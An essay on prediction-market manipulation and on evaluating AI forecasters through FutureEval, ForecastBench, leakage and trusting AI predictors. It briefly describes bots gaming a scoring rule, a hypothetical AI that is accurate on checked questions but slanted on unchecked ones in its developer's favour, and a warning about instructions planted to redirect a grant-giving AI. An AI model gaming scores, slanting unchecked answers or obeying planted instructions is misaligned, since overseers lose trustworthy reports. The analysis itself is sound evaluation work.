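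Waiting to trade is a mistake when two traders have the same information, because whoever trades first takes all the profit. Traders are tempted to wait when their information is worth more combined than separately.

Organisers may notice accounts that repeatedly push a price one way and soon trade heavily in the other direction. Honest traders also reverse themselves when news arrives, so this pattern is only a reason to look more closely. Letting each person trade only once prevents bluffing but also stops people from updating. An unpredictable closing time makes waiting riskier. Tournaments that average scores over the whole time a question is open also discourage waiting, because late forecasters miss the score they could have earned earlier.

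An older kind of bluff involved no trade. In New York, people publicly offered bets at misleading odds and withdrew the offer when someone accepted. Newspapers called this the "Old Tammany Trick", after the city's Democratic party machine. Rhode and Strumpf found 27 newspaper accusations of such bluffs or of sham bets between partners, and the alleged incidents had little or no effect on prices. A modern exchange can prevent the trick by making offers binding while they are displayed.

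### Trading with oneself

A wash trade is a sham bet between partners or between two accounts with one owner. Passing $500 of contracts back and forth between two accounts 100 times creates $50,000 of apparent trading and risks only the fees. People who take volume as a sign of reliability may trust a price that only one person set. In Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment, markets with more trading in the previous 24 hours recovered faster, but sham trading would not bring in the independent traders who correct mistakes.

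Wash trades can also create a false record of skill. Suppose the market price is 50 cents and someone who owns two accounts sells from one to the other at 30. The buying account can resell at 50 for a profit of 20 cents, while the selling account gives up the same amount. If the owner does this on ten events, the buying account will have ten wins out of ten, which is enough to pass the test that Gomez-Cram and colleagues used to identify skilled accounts.

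Such transfers are risky in a busy market because a stranger may take the cheap offer first. Investigators can look for accounts that trade mainly with each other and end up with no combined position. This is easier on Polymarket, whose transaction history is public, than on an exchange with private records. Once investigators have linked the accounts, they can add up the profits and losses, and the apparent skill disappears. This trick doesn't work in a tournament that scores stated probabilities, because there are no trades.

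### Exploiting the settlement

A contract pays according to its written rules, which may differ from what most people think the question means. In 2000 the Iowa market's main presidential contract paid on the national popular vote, not on who became president. When television networks declared George W. Bush the winner on election night, the price of a Bush contract rose to nearly a dollar, according to Rhode and Strumpf, although it was already apparent that Al Gore would win the popular vote. The mispricing didn't fully disappear until the next day. Someone who had read the rules could have bought Gore contracts very cheaply and collected a dollar on each. An organiser can learn little from such a profit about how well the trader forecasts elections, because it comes from reading the rules carefully.

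Traders may also put pressure on whoever decides the outcome. Someone who has bought 100,000 contracts at 20 cents makes $80,000 if the question settles as Yes and loses $20,000 if it settles as No. This $100,000 difference gives them a strong motive to bribe or threaten an official, or a journalist whose report will decide the question. The person who settles the question may have a stake too. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that users create most of the markets on Manifold and also settle them. Other traders might try to cause the event themselves.

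Organisers can reduce these risks by naming a source and a deadline in advance, saying what happens if the source is wrong or disappears, and barring those who settle questions from betting on them. Limiting stakes also reduces what anyone can gain from a false settlement. The Iowa market was already limiting each trader to $500 before 2000.

Cancelling disputed questions can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening, and forecasters expect the organiser to cancel the question in half of the cases where it happens, perhaps because surprising outcomes attract more complaints. Then 10% of cases will count as Yes, 80% will count as No and the other 10% won't count. A forecaster who believes 20% gets the best expected score by reporting about 11%. Organisers should therefore decide before they know the outcome whether a question is too unclear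 to use.

### Inside information

In the best-known case of alleged insider trading on a prediction market, federal prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier, in April 2026 with using classified information about the operation to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. According to ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), the indictment alleges that Van Dyke spent about $33,934 on 13 Polymarket trades between 27 December and 2 January, and made a profit of about $409,881. The trades included bets that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January.

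Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty. His trial opened in New York on 8 December 2026, and ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro’s capture* (2026) reports the opening arguments. The prosecution said that he had broken an oath to protect classified information. The defence said that the bets didn't use non-public information and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's capture when Van Dyke placed them. Polymarket had noticed the trades and reported them to the government.

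The case also tests whether federal commodities law covers such bets. The defence asked the judge to dismiss the charges, arguing that the contracts were not swaps, a type of financial contract that the law regulates. The judge refused but left that question for the trial, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*.

#### How common it may be

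Two estimates suggest the problem goes well beyond one soldier, though neither proves that any particular trader had inside information. According to Nechepurenko, Mitts and Ofir examined more than 210,000 pairings of a Polymarket account with a market, from 2023 to early 2026. They looked for unusually large, profitable and one-sided bets placed shortly before an event, and estimated that these bets made $143 million in anomalous profit. In one case, six new accounts made about $1.2 million by betting on an Iranian strike on Israel in the hours before it happened in October 2024. But the total may include some lucky or skilful bets, because the method treats profit as a sign of suspicion and doesn't explicitly separate skill from luck.

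Gomez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts, about 0.1% of those they studied. Their owners had opened them shortly before a single event, traded and profited above set thresholds, and then stopped trading. Three of the flagged accounts appear to match the Van Dyke indictment, and the profit of the largest matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar. This is some evidence that the method works, but Nechepurenko notes that nobody has measured how many of the 1,950 accounts were traded on inside information. A newcomer who joined for one big event, won, and then lost interest would look much the same.

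#### Are insiders good forecasters?

An insider's trades can make a price more accurate. *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* reports that the flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did. But Gomez-Cram and colleagues found that these accounts were too concentrated on separate events to explain the market's overall accuracy. People who only want to forecast one event may still benefit from such trades, although the price could also reveal a secret operation to its target.

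The same trades mislead an organiser who is looking for talent. Someone who knows about a planned raid may have no special insight into elections or interest rates. Their success may carry over to other questions about the same operation, but only while they have access to secrets. Gomez-Cram and colleagues' skill test excludes accounts opened for one bet, but not people who regularly receive secret information.

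Scored tournaments are also vulnerable to insiders. If an insider forecasts 99% when everyone else forecasts 10%, and the event happens, the insider's peer score is about 229. A good forecaster who gains 5 points per question would need about 46 questions to match it. Proper scoring can't correct for this, because the insider has honestly reported a well-founded belief.

The organiser can check the ranking by recalculating it without each person's best question, or without all the questions on one subject. A forecaster whose lead disappears may have been lucky or had inside information, and either way the organiser needs more evidence before relying on them elsewhere. The recalculated ranking shouldn't become the official one, because people who know that their best result won't count have a reason to change their forecasts. Entrants can also declare any connection to a question before they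 answer it, so that the organiser can use their forecast without counting it towards their rank.

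## Running a fair test of AI forecasters

Proper scoring rules work the same way for bots as for people, but much else about the test changes. Organisers struggle to get enough answers from each person, whereas a bot can answer as many questions as its owner will pay for. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a commercial system that took five minutes and $8 of credits to estimate the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, a price at which 1,000 forecasts would cost about $8,000.

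Organisers can also run controlled experiments on bots. In its Spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, which had the same instructions but different language models or ways of searching for news. It entered eight of the models in both a standard version and one that reasoned for longer. The longer-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. If longer reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries, but the pairs were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

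It is harder, however, to define what counts as one forecaster when the entrant is a bot. A bot may give different probabilities when run twice on the same question, and Alur and colleagues found single runs so unstable that a system had to combine many of them to forecast well. The organiser should decide in advance whether an entry is one run or an average, because an owner who chooses the best run afterwards is mostly selecting for luck. Metaculus lets owners change their bots during a season, so a good record may come partly from a version that no longer exists. A developer who enters twenty versions, like a person with twenty accounts, has twenty chances of a lucky result.

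The most serious difference is that a bot may already know the answers.

### Backtests and leaked answers

In a backtest, a bot forecasts questions that have already settled, as if it were still the day they opened. This can produce thousands of scored forecasts in a day, while a live test has to wait for the events. The danger is that information from after the forecasting date reaches the bot, which is called leakage.

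A model may have learned some of the answers in training. Alur and colleagues give the example of a test published in 2023 with a question about who will win the 2024 US presidential election. A model trained on later text may already know the answer. The tester can avoid this by using only questions that settled after the model's training data ends, but this works only if the developer has stated that date correctly.

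Search is another source of leaks. A search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date may still return one edited later. Alur and colleagues describe such a cutoff as surprisingly hard to enforce, and cite a warning by Paleka and colleagues in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*.

Even the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a tester in 2026 collects questions that were written in 2024 and have since settled, and one asks whether a company will go bankrupt before 2030. That question can only have settled by 2026 if the answer was Yes. A bot that says 99% to every such question will get a nearly perfect score on them. The tester can prevent this by keeping only questions whose original deadline has passed.

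Small leaks matter because good forecasters' scores differ so little. The AIA Forecaster, the system that Alur and colleagues built at Bridgewater, had a Brier score of 0.108 on settled ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median forecast. The researchers checked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. If leaks revealed the answers to 3% of the questions, they would lower an average score of 0.11 by about 0.003, which is the system's entire lead. The correction for timid forecasts improved the system's score by about twice that much, and it would have helped the superforecasters too. The backtest is decent evidence that the system forecasts about as well as the superforecasters did, but it can't show which is better.

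### Metaculus's live test

In a live test, everyone forecasts before the outcome is known. Metaculus has run one since 2024, now called FutureEval, which compares bots with its Pro Forecasters ("Pros"), people it selects for their records on the site and their clear explanations. The Spring 2026 season worked like this:

1. Metaculus released a new question every two hours and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer it.
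2. It gave about a third of the questions, chosen mostly at random, to ten Pros as well. They had three days for each and could discuss it with one another.
3. It hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, and the bots' forecasts from the Pros, until the question closed.
4. It ranked the bots by their total peer scores on the other two-thirds of the questions and put the top ten in a team.
5. It combined each team's forecasts, using the median for yes/no questions, and calculated the bot team's head-to-head score against the Pros on the shared questions.

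The fourth step uses separate questions, so a bot can't make the team through luck on the shared ones. The ranking is still noisy. The bot cassi finished sixth over all the questions but missed the team because it ranked lower on the separate ones.

Ranking bots by total score instead of average score keeps bots that did well on only a few questions out of the top ranks. A bot called futuresearch had a top-five average score but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 of the 297 questions that counted.

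Some problems arise only with machines. Metaculus originally treated the answers to some whole-number questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, as continuous quantities. A few bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none in between, which raised their scores without making their forecasts more informative. People couldn't easily do the same because they have to set their forecasts by hand on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions to a form that removes the advantage.

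#### Results by season

A head-to-head score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

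*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the Summer 2026 result, and the interval for that result is derived from the reported p-value of 0.935. A score of −20 means that the bot team typically assigned the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the Pros assigned it. A score of −1.25 corresponds to about 99%.

The bots clearly improved between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026. The change is about four times its standard error, far more than luck would normally produce. The timing of the improvement is less clear, because Metaculus reported no comparison with Pros for its autumn 2025 bot tournament.

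Better software around the models probably explains part of the improvement. The best of Metaculus's own simple bots came second out of 96 in Q2 2025 but only 18th out of 173 in Spring 2026, as other developers built more elaborate systems for searching and reasoning. Newer models may also explain some of the difference, because the top ten independent developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine of them used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best bot used GPT-5.1.

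Neither 2026 result shows that the teams are equal. Together, the two seasons put the Pros about one point ahead, give or take three, so the Pros could have a modest lead or the bots a small one. If the true gap were 1.25 points and luck mattered as much as it did in Spring, Metaculus would need about 840 shared questions, compared with Spring's 99, to be fairly confident that the gap was real.

The Pros did better than the bot team on 64% of the shared questions in Spring, but this doesn't prove that they were more accurate. A forecaster who says 90% for events with an 80% chance will do better on four questions out of five than a rival who says 80%, but will still score worse overall because the occasional misses lose so many points. The bots won many of their questions by larger margins than the Pros won theirs, which brought the average scores close together.

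In Spring, the bot team beat the Pros by 3.5 points on questions with numeric answers, but trailed them by 2.5 points on yes/no questions and by 5.0 points on multiple-choice questions. Metaculus advises against reading much into these differences because there were only nine multiple-choice questions.

FutureEval is good evidence about forecasts made once, a few weeks or months ahead. It doesn't test how well people and bots update their forecasts as news arrives, and it can't show who is better at questions that take years to settle.

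#### Individual bots and large teams

Individual bots compare less well with individual Pros. In Spring, Pros would have taken nine of the top ten places in a joint ranking on the shared questions. The best Pro had an average peer score of 25.3 and the best bot 20.5, though luck could account for a difference of that size. Wilson reports that in Summer, Pros took the top four places but only six of the top ten. The number of bots had also risen from 173 to 274, which made it more likely that one would rank near the top by luck.

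The Pros did well individually even though the two teams were nearly level, probably because they could read one another's forecasts and comments. Each Pro's forecast therefore already contained some of the group's knowledge. The bots worked separately and gained more from having their forecasts combined. In Spring, the top bot alone scored −4.5 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

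Adding more bots made the team worse. In Summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In Spring, performance began to decline once the team grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at about 50 bots. Combining forecasts cancels errors only when they point in different directions, and weak bots often share the same errors. If weak bots outnumber good ones, they can also determine the median. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, the Pros and the ten best bots say 88%, and the other 264 bots say 75%. The median of all the bots is 75%, and this team would score about 7 points worse than the Pros on average.

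The test is much less useful for finding the single best bot. The top ten in Spring had average peer scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with intervals about 8.5 points wide, so GreeneiBot2's first place is weak evidence that it was the best.

### ForecastBench and the dispute over parity

ForecastBench has many more questions than FutureEval but no people forecasting alongside the current bots. Every two weeks, the Forecasting Research Institute releases 500 questions, half of each type:

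- Dataset questions, which software writes from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.
- Market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

Dataset questions suit bots because they can quickly calculate, for example, how often a share price has risen over similar periods in the past. Market questions more often require judgement about unusual events. Alur and colleagues complain that some questions in both ForecastBench and FutureEval, such as those about chess players' ratings or podcast rankings, have little practical value.

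In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' overall scores were statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters' median forecast. A system from the company Cassi AI led, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no other AI system had done except one anonymous entry. In preliminary results, 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on dataset questions.

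The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a difference at least this large, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are compatible with parity and with modest differences in either direction. The institute says the evidence fits parity better than it fits AI being ahead.

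The comparison with humans rests on little data. In *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data, Dominus (2026) reports that the human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. Only 57 of their market questions have settled, compared with 521 dataset questions. The two types of question count equally towards the overall score, so each market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset question.

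#### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied a week later. In *Not So Fast*, it repeats its complaint that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute agrees that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. No adjustment can show how well the same people would do today, when they could use AI for research.

The company also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Because teamwork improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, ForecastBench probably understates what a superforecaster team can do.

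However, the design favours the humans in one way. A commenter on *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that ForecastBench compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A bot could therefore beat most individual superforecasters and still fall short of the human score. It could also match that score without matching a superforecaster team. The mismatch matters less for the current leaders, since Cassi's system also combines several models.

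Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are a special test of judgement. Two of the institute's own examples are whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. A bot can forecast both fairly well using sports and climate statistics.

Allowing many entries can also make the test unfair. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who warned that if developers keep entering systems, one will eventually beat the human score by chance.

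Testing both sides again on the same questions is the obvious way to settle the dispute. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Good Judgment argues that a round like the last one would not fix the main fault. It wants a continuing contest in which people and bots can both update their forecasts on questions that real decision makers have asked. In July it also cited Metaculus's reports that Pros were leading "by a large margin", but the later results for Spring and Summer 2026 do not support that.

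### Bots that echo the market price

The most important objection is that bots may be copying the market price when they answer market questions. ForecastBench shows most entrants the price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Good Judgment notes that forecasts by GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A bot that repeated the price could score well without telling the organiser anything new.

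Dominus calculated how good that score would be. The table shows only market questions, as of August 2026. It uses the Brier Index, the scale from 0 to 100 on which always saying 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
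| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's leading entry | 76.6 |

When they weren't given the market price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than always saying 50%. Giving them the price improved their scores by over 16 points, but they would have scored even better by copying it. These models have fewer tools than the leading entries, so these results don't show how well the best systems could do without a price.

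Dominus found that 442 of the 527 entries with enough settled questions did significantly worse than the market price. This slightly overstates the market's advantage, because Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters saw but uses the price on the day forecasts were due. That later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084, and nobody could have copied it from the question. In a looser comparison with the price that entrants did see, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying it.

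Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to a convincing lead over the market. Their Brier scores were better than the due-date price's by 0.022 and 0.017, respectively. Each lead was significant on its own, but neither remains significant after correcting for the 527 entries tested. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had named them in advance. This argument works well for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already leading on many of the same questions.

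Good Judgment's objection about echoing prices also applies to people. The superforecasters saw market prices in 2024, and one explained a forecast by saying the current price of 36% seemed about right. A close match alone doesn't prove that a person or a bot is copying the price, but an organiser can find out more about a bot by running it twice, with and without the price.

#### Adding information to a market

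A bot can also be useful without beating the market. Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from a prediction market with plenty of trading. Its forecasts were slightly less accurate than the market price, but a combination of the two was more accurate than the price alone.

Averaging a bot's forecast with the market price can beat the market alone, even if the bot is less accurate, because their errors partly cancel. Suppose the market is always 10 percentage points away from the true chance and the bot is always 12 points away, each upwards or downwards independently at random. These errors add 0.0100 to the market's expected Brier score and 0.0144 to the bot's, but only 0.0061 to the score of their average. A bot that copied the price would produce no such gain. An organiser who already has a market should therefore measure how much each bot improves the combined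 forecast, which may rank the bots differently from their own scores.

The main market comparison was a backtest, so leakage could have contributed to the result. Alur and colleagues also ran a live test on active markets in August 2025, in which the system did about as well as the market price. That test covered only 64 questions, too few to show which was better.

Good Judgment's reply describes a similar test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The system did about as well as the market and, according to its own output, relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better, according to Good Judgment. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a chance in the low 90s in percentage terms and the AI system was at times below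 90%.

They were right, but one success is weak evidence. It would be much better evidence if superforecasters disagreed with the market on a series of decisions and were usually right.

### Open contests and trading profits

The Metaculus Cup lets bots and the public compete on the same questions, about fifty each season. People took the first two places in the Spring 2026 Cup, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes led with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588, then the bots cassi and manticAI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots held five of the top ten places. Earlier that summer, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning. The Fall Cup has no final standings yet because it runs until 1 January 2027 (Metaculus, 2026).

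These results show that good bots can now compete with the site's best human forecasters, but fifty questions are far too few to tell who is best. Two people and two bots from the Spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the Summer Cup, but another leading bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had fallen to 40th. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares the results to exhibition matches.

The Cup also tests different abilities from FutureEval. Contestants can update their forecasts, which favours bots that can check the news at any hour. They can also see the crowd's forecast once the site reveals it, so bots can copy people, and people can copy one another. The incentives differ too, because bots can enter the Cup but can't win its prizes, according to Metaculus's (2026) announcement of its Summer bot tournament.

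Bots can win money in Market Pulse, a Metaculus tournament about finance that rewards frequent updating. Preseen's bot won one of these contests, beating every human entrant. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best people and bots are too close to rank, but guesses that bots are slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead elsewhere.

The most dramatic evidence for AI forecasters comes from Preseen, whose founder told Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder of another company, FutureSearch, reported beating the stock market by 25% and doing similarly well on prediction markets. Neither account comes with a published list of trades.

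If the Kalshi figures are right and the account received no further deposits, it turned $35 into $2 million, which a trader chosen in advance would be unlikely to do by luck. When every bet is at fair odds, no strategy gives more than a 35 in 2 million chance of doing so, or about 1 in 57,000. But people hear about the traders who succeed and not about the rest. If 57,000 people started with $35 and kept staking everything on long shots at fair odds, we could expect about one of them to finish with $2 million.

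Even if the profit came from skill, it may not have come from better forecasts. Astral Codex Ten points out that many people can beat a prediction market, but they may spend hours finding a mispriced contract and then be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A bot can search hundreds of markets a week, so it could make a fortune while being no more accurate on each question than a good human forecaster.

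Such profits also tend to run out. The founder said the AI could not multiply its money as much again in the next seven months, because it had already taken most of the easy profits on Kalshi and similar bots were now competing for the rest. To measure how well a trading bot forecasts, an organiser should have it give probabilities on new questions and score those, as the Good Judgment Project did with its best human traders.

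## Choosing an AI predictor to rely on

The best AI systems now forecast short-term events about as well as the best people do. Several writers have proposed some version of letting these systems compete under honest scoring, finding the strongest, and consulting it on questions that matter. All of these proposals involve trusting a forecaster on questions where nobody has tested it, and a good score alone doesn't justify that trust.

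### Markets, juries and a licence to hold opinions

In *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes one version, which he calls "info finance". He suggests starting from a fact that someone wants to know and designing a market to reveal it. In a decision market, for example, traders bet on how some measure of success would turn out under each of two options, and the organiser compares the prices.

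Most decisions are too small to attract human traders, because few people will research a question for days to win a few dollars. Buterin, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance*, expects AI to change this and produce fairly good information "even on markets with $10 of volume". A company could also use AI traders on subjects that bore human bettors, and give them confidential data that it would never show the public.

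If AI does all the trading, though, the market may be unnecessary. The organiser could ask five AI systems for their probabilities and take the median, which is simpler and leaves a record of each system's forecasts. Markets also tend to misprice distant events. Suppose a contract on an event before 2040 trades at 2.2 cents, and a trader knows the right price is 1 cent. To bet against the event, the trader pays 97.8 cents for a contract worth 99 cents, a gain of 1.2% over about 13 years. The trader would earn more from a savings account, so the price stays wrong.

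#### Predicting a human jury

Some questions have no outcome to wait for, such as how much a piece of free software has contributed to Ethereum. For these, Buterin adopts an idea of Hanson's. A trusted but expensive panel of people judges perhaps 1 in 10,000 cases, and traders or AI systems predict what the panel would decide in every case. If the organiser picks the panel's cases at random, the predictors have to take every case seriously. *Distilled Human Judgment: Reifying AI Alignment* compares this to a teacher who marks 100 of 1,000 assignments, finds the AI whose marks best match those 100, and lets it mark the rest.

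Rare checks deter slanted answers only if the penalties are large. If a developer can gain $100 from a slanted answer and the panel checks one answer in ten, the penalty must exceed $1,000. If the panel checks one answer in 10,000, the penalty must exceed $1 million.

The Ethereum Foundation has tried the idea in Deep Funding, a project that divides grants among open-source software projects. Jurors compared pairs of projects and said how many times more valuable one was than the other. Developers submitted 30 entries to a contest to predict these judgments, and the organisers used the winning model to divide the money, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The organisers also ran a market on the same judgments and subsidised ten model builders to trade in it. Five made a profit and three made a small loss.

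The jury was the weak point. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that when two jurors compared the same pair of major Ethereum projects, they preferred the same one only 63% of the time (based on 60 pairs), compared with 50% by chance. If all the pairs were equally difficult, even an AI that always predicted the majority view would match an individual juror only about 75% of the time. Jurors agreed 89% of the time on 28 pairs of more varied software.

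Jurors also exaggerated. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, which describes the software for a later round, reports that when comparing two projects, the typical juror called one five times as valuable as the other, while all the answers together implied a typical ratio of 1.8. One juror rated a project 999 times as valuable as another, and the higher-rated project received roughly a quarter of the funding after the organisers combined all the answers.

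Only about 20 jurors completed the later round. To help them, the software showed an AI-written summary of each project and an AI's suggested answer. Jurors liked the summaries, but the suggestions could make the jurors' answers less useful as a check on the models. If jurors drift towards the suggested answers, a model that predicts those answers will score well even when they are wrong.

Buterin prefers a jury and competing models to a single AI in charge. In a post reported in CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”*, he warned that if one AI handed out funding, people would plant instructions telling it to give them all the money. In his alternative, anyone can submit a model and anyone can trigger a check by the jury.

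#### Letting an accurate AI have opinions

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a strong forecasting record could justify letting an AI hold opinions on controversial questions. AI companies mostly keep their chatbots neutral on these questions, which avoids offence but withholds advice where careful thought might help most. Under Alexander's proposal, a benchmark would determine which reasoning to trust, instead of a company or a government. In an election, the AI would describe what was likely to happen under each candidate, such as a recession or a boom, and leave the choice to the voter.

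Rival AIs might disagree because their makers biased them. Alexander would then trust whichever one wins the others' money in prediction markets, or simply use the market price. But wealth is a noisy measure of skill, and traders can profit by correcting a bias only if the question settles soon enough to justify tying up their money.

### From a good record to an important decision

Alexander's own behaviour is also a good test of the proposal, because he didn't follow it. He asked AI forecasters from two companies, FutureSearch and Preseen, for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. Their forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. Alexander's movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty, and he didn't give up on it. He decided the question was probably outside the range where these systems are good, and pointed out that AI experts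 have beaten superforecasters at predicting AI before. He admitted this was "a bad look" in an essay that expects other people to trust AI forecasters too little.

It is reasonable to reject an AI system's answer because its record doesn't cover that kind of question, but anyone who dislikes an answer can use this excuse. It is more convincing from someone who decided, before asking, which questions the record covers.

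No realistic track record could show which of the two answers is better. If such events really have a 1% chance, an organiser would need about 740 independent questions to distinguish, with 95% confidence, a system that always forecasts 1% from one that always forecasts 2.2%, and there will never be that many comparable treaties.

Both systems gave low numbers, which is some evidence, but less than it seems. They also gave similar probabilities, 7% and 8.8%, that the rate of colds will halve by 2040, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. But AI systems learn from much of the same text and search the same web, so they can easily share a mistake.

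The forecast also isn't enough to decide whether to support the treaty. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign for it needs to know how much the campaign would raise the chance of success. Raising it from 1% to 2% might be worth a great deal, but a campaign would be worthless if the treaty had a 60% chance with or without it.

#### Conditional questions

Asking for the chance of a treaty if the campaign goes ahead doesn't fully solve this, because the campaign may go ahead only when conditions are already favourable. In Alexander's example, the Democrats are choosing between Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Gavin Newsom as their candidate for president. Suppose Ocasio-Cortez would have a 90% chance of winning in an economic crisis and 45% otherwise, while Newsom would have 95% and 50%, making him the better choice either way. If the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez in a crisis and Newsom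 otherwise, the correct conditional forecasts are 90% for her and 50% for him. A proper score rewards those forecasts, although they would mislead a party that used them to choose its candidate.

After seeing a draft of Alexander's essay, FutureSearch added an option to ask directly for the effect of a choice. Such an estimate is closer to what a decision maker needs, but nobody can score it in the usual way, because only one of the candidates will run.

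#### Accurate where people score it, slanted elsewhere

An AI could also be accurate on every question that people score and slanted on the rest. For example, two systems could give identical answers to all questions that settle within a year, but on longer questions one might give its best estimate while the other adds 10 percentage points to the chance that its developer's technology will succeed. If only the short questions are scored, the two have the same record and no scoring rule can tell them apart. A system could also become slanted by accident, since training on questions that settle quickly may not correct its mistakes about 2040.

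Random checks help only when an AI can't tell which answers people will check. Deep Funding can meet this condition because the jury might examine any pair of projects. But a forecasting question usually includes a deadline, so an AI can easily tell whether anyone will score the answer soon.

In his study of experts, Tetlock found that human forecasters' skill on short-term questions only partly carries over to long-term ones. Today's AI forecasters are too new to have a long-term record.

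### Checking answers before the outcome is known

People can at least check whether an AI's answers are consistent with each other. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked AI forecasters groups of related questions separately and looked for contradictions. The table shows four of their ten checks, with invented examples.

| Check | Rule | Answers that break it |
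|---|---|---|
| Opposites | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 50% that a party wins, 60% that it doesn't |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) can't exceed P(B) | 30% for winning a final, 25% for reaching it |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 40% for A, 50% for B if A, 30% for both |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the weighted average of P(A if B) and P(A if not B) | 50% for A, but 60% if B and 55% if not B |

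They measured each contradiction by the profit that it would guarantee to someone betting against the forecaster. If an AI gives 60% to each of two candidates and will trade at those prices, someone can sell it a contract on each for $1.20 in total and never pay out more than $1. Paleka and colleagues assumed that the AI trades by Hanson's logarithmic rule. For a probability p for an event and r for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is then

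−2 ln(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

This comes to about 0.010 for answers of 50% and 60%, and 0.057 for answers of 89% and 1%. Both pairs add up to a total 10 points away from 100%, but the measure gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%.

The researchers ran the checks on forecasters built from eight language models and compared the results with the forecasters' Brier scores on resolved questions. The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks on conditional probabilities, but other checks revealed little about accuracy. The models ranged from small to very capable, and general ability probably improves both consistency and accuracy, so the correlation could be much weaker among leading systems.

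Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. The system did better on the consistency checks that guided the adjustments, but it did no better on other checks and was no more accurate. A biased system can also pass every check if it applies the same bias throughout. Consistency checks can therefore give good reason to distrust a forecaster but only weak reason to trust one.

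The checks are still useful to someone with only one hard question. A user who doubts the 1% treaty forecast could ask the same system for the chance of any US–China treaty to slow AI, and for the chance that such a treaty, if signed, would rely on cryptographic verification. Answers of 10% and 30% would imply 3%, which contradicts the original forecast. Answers of 3% and 33% would fit it, and would show that the forecast is low mainly because the system gives any such treaty a low probability.

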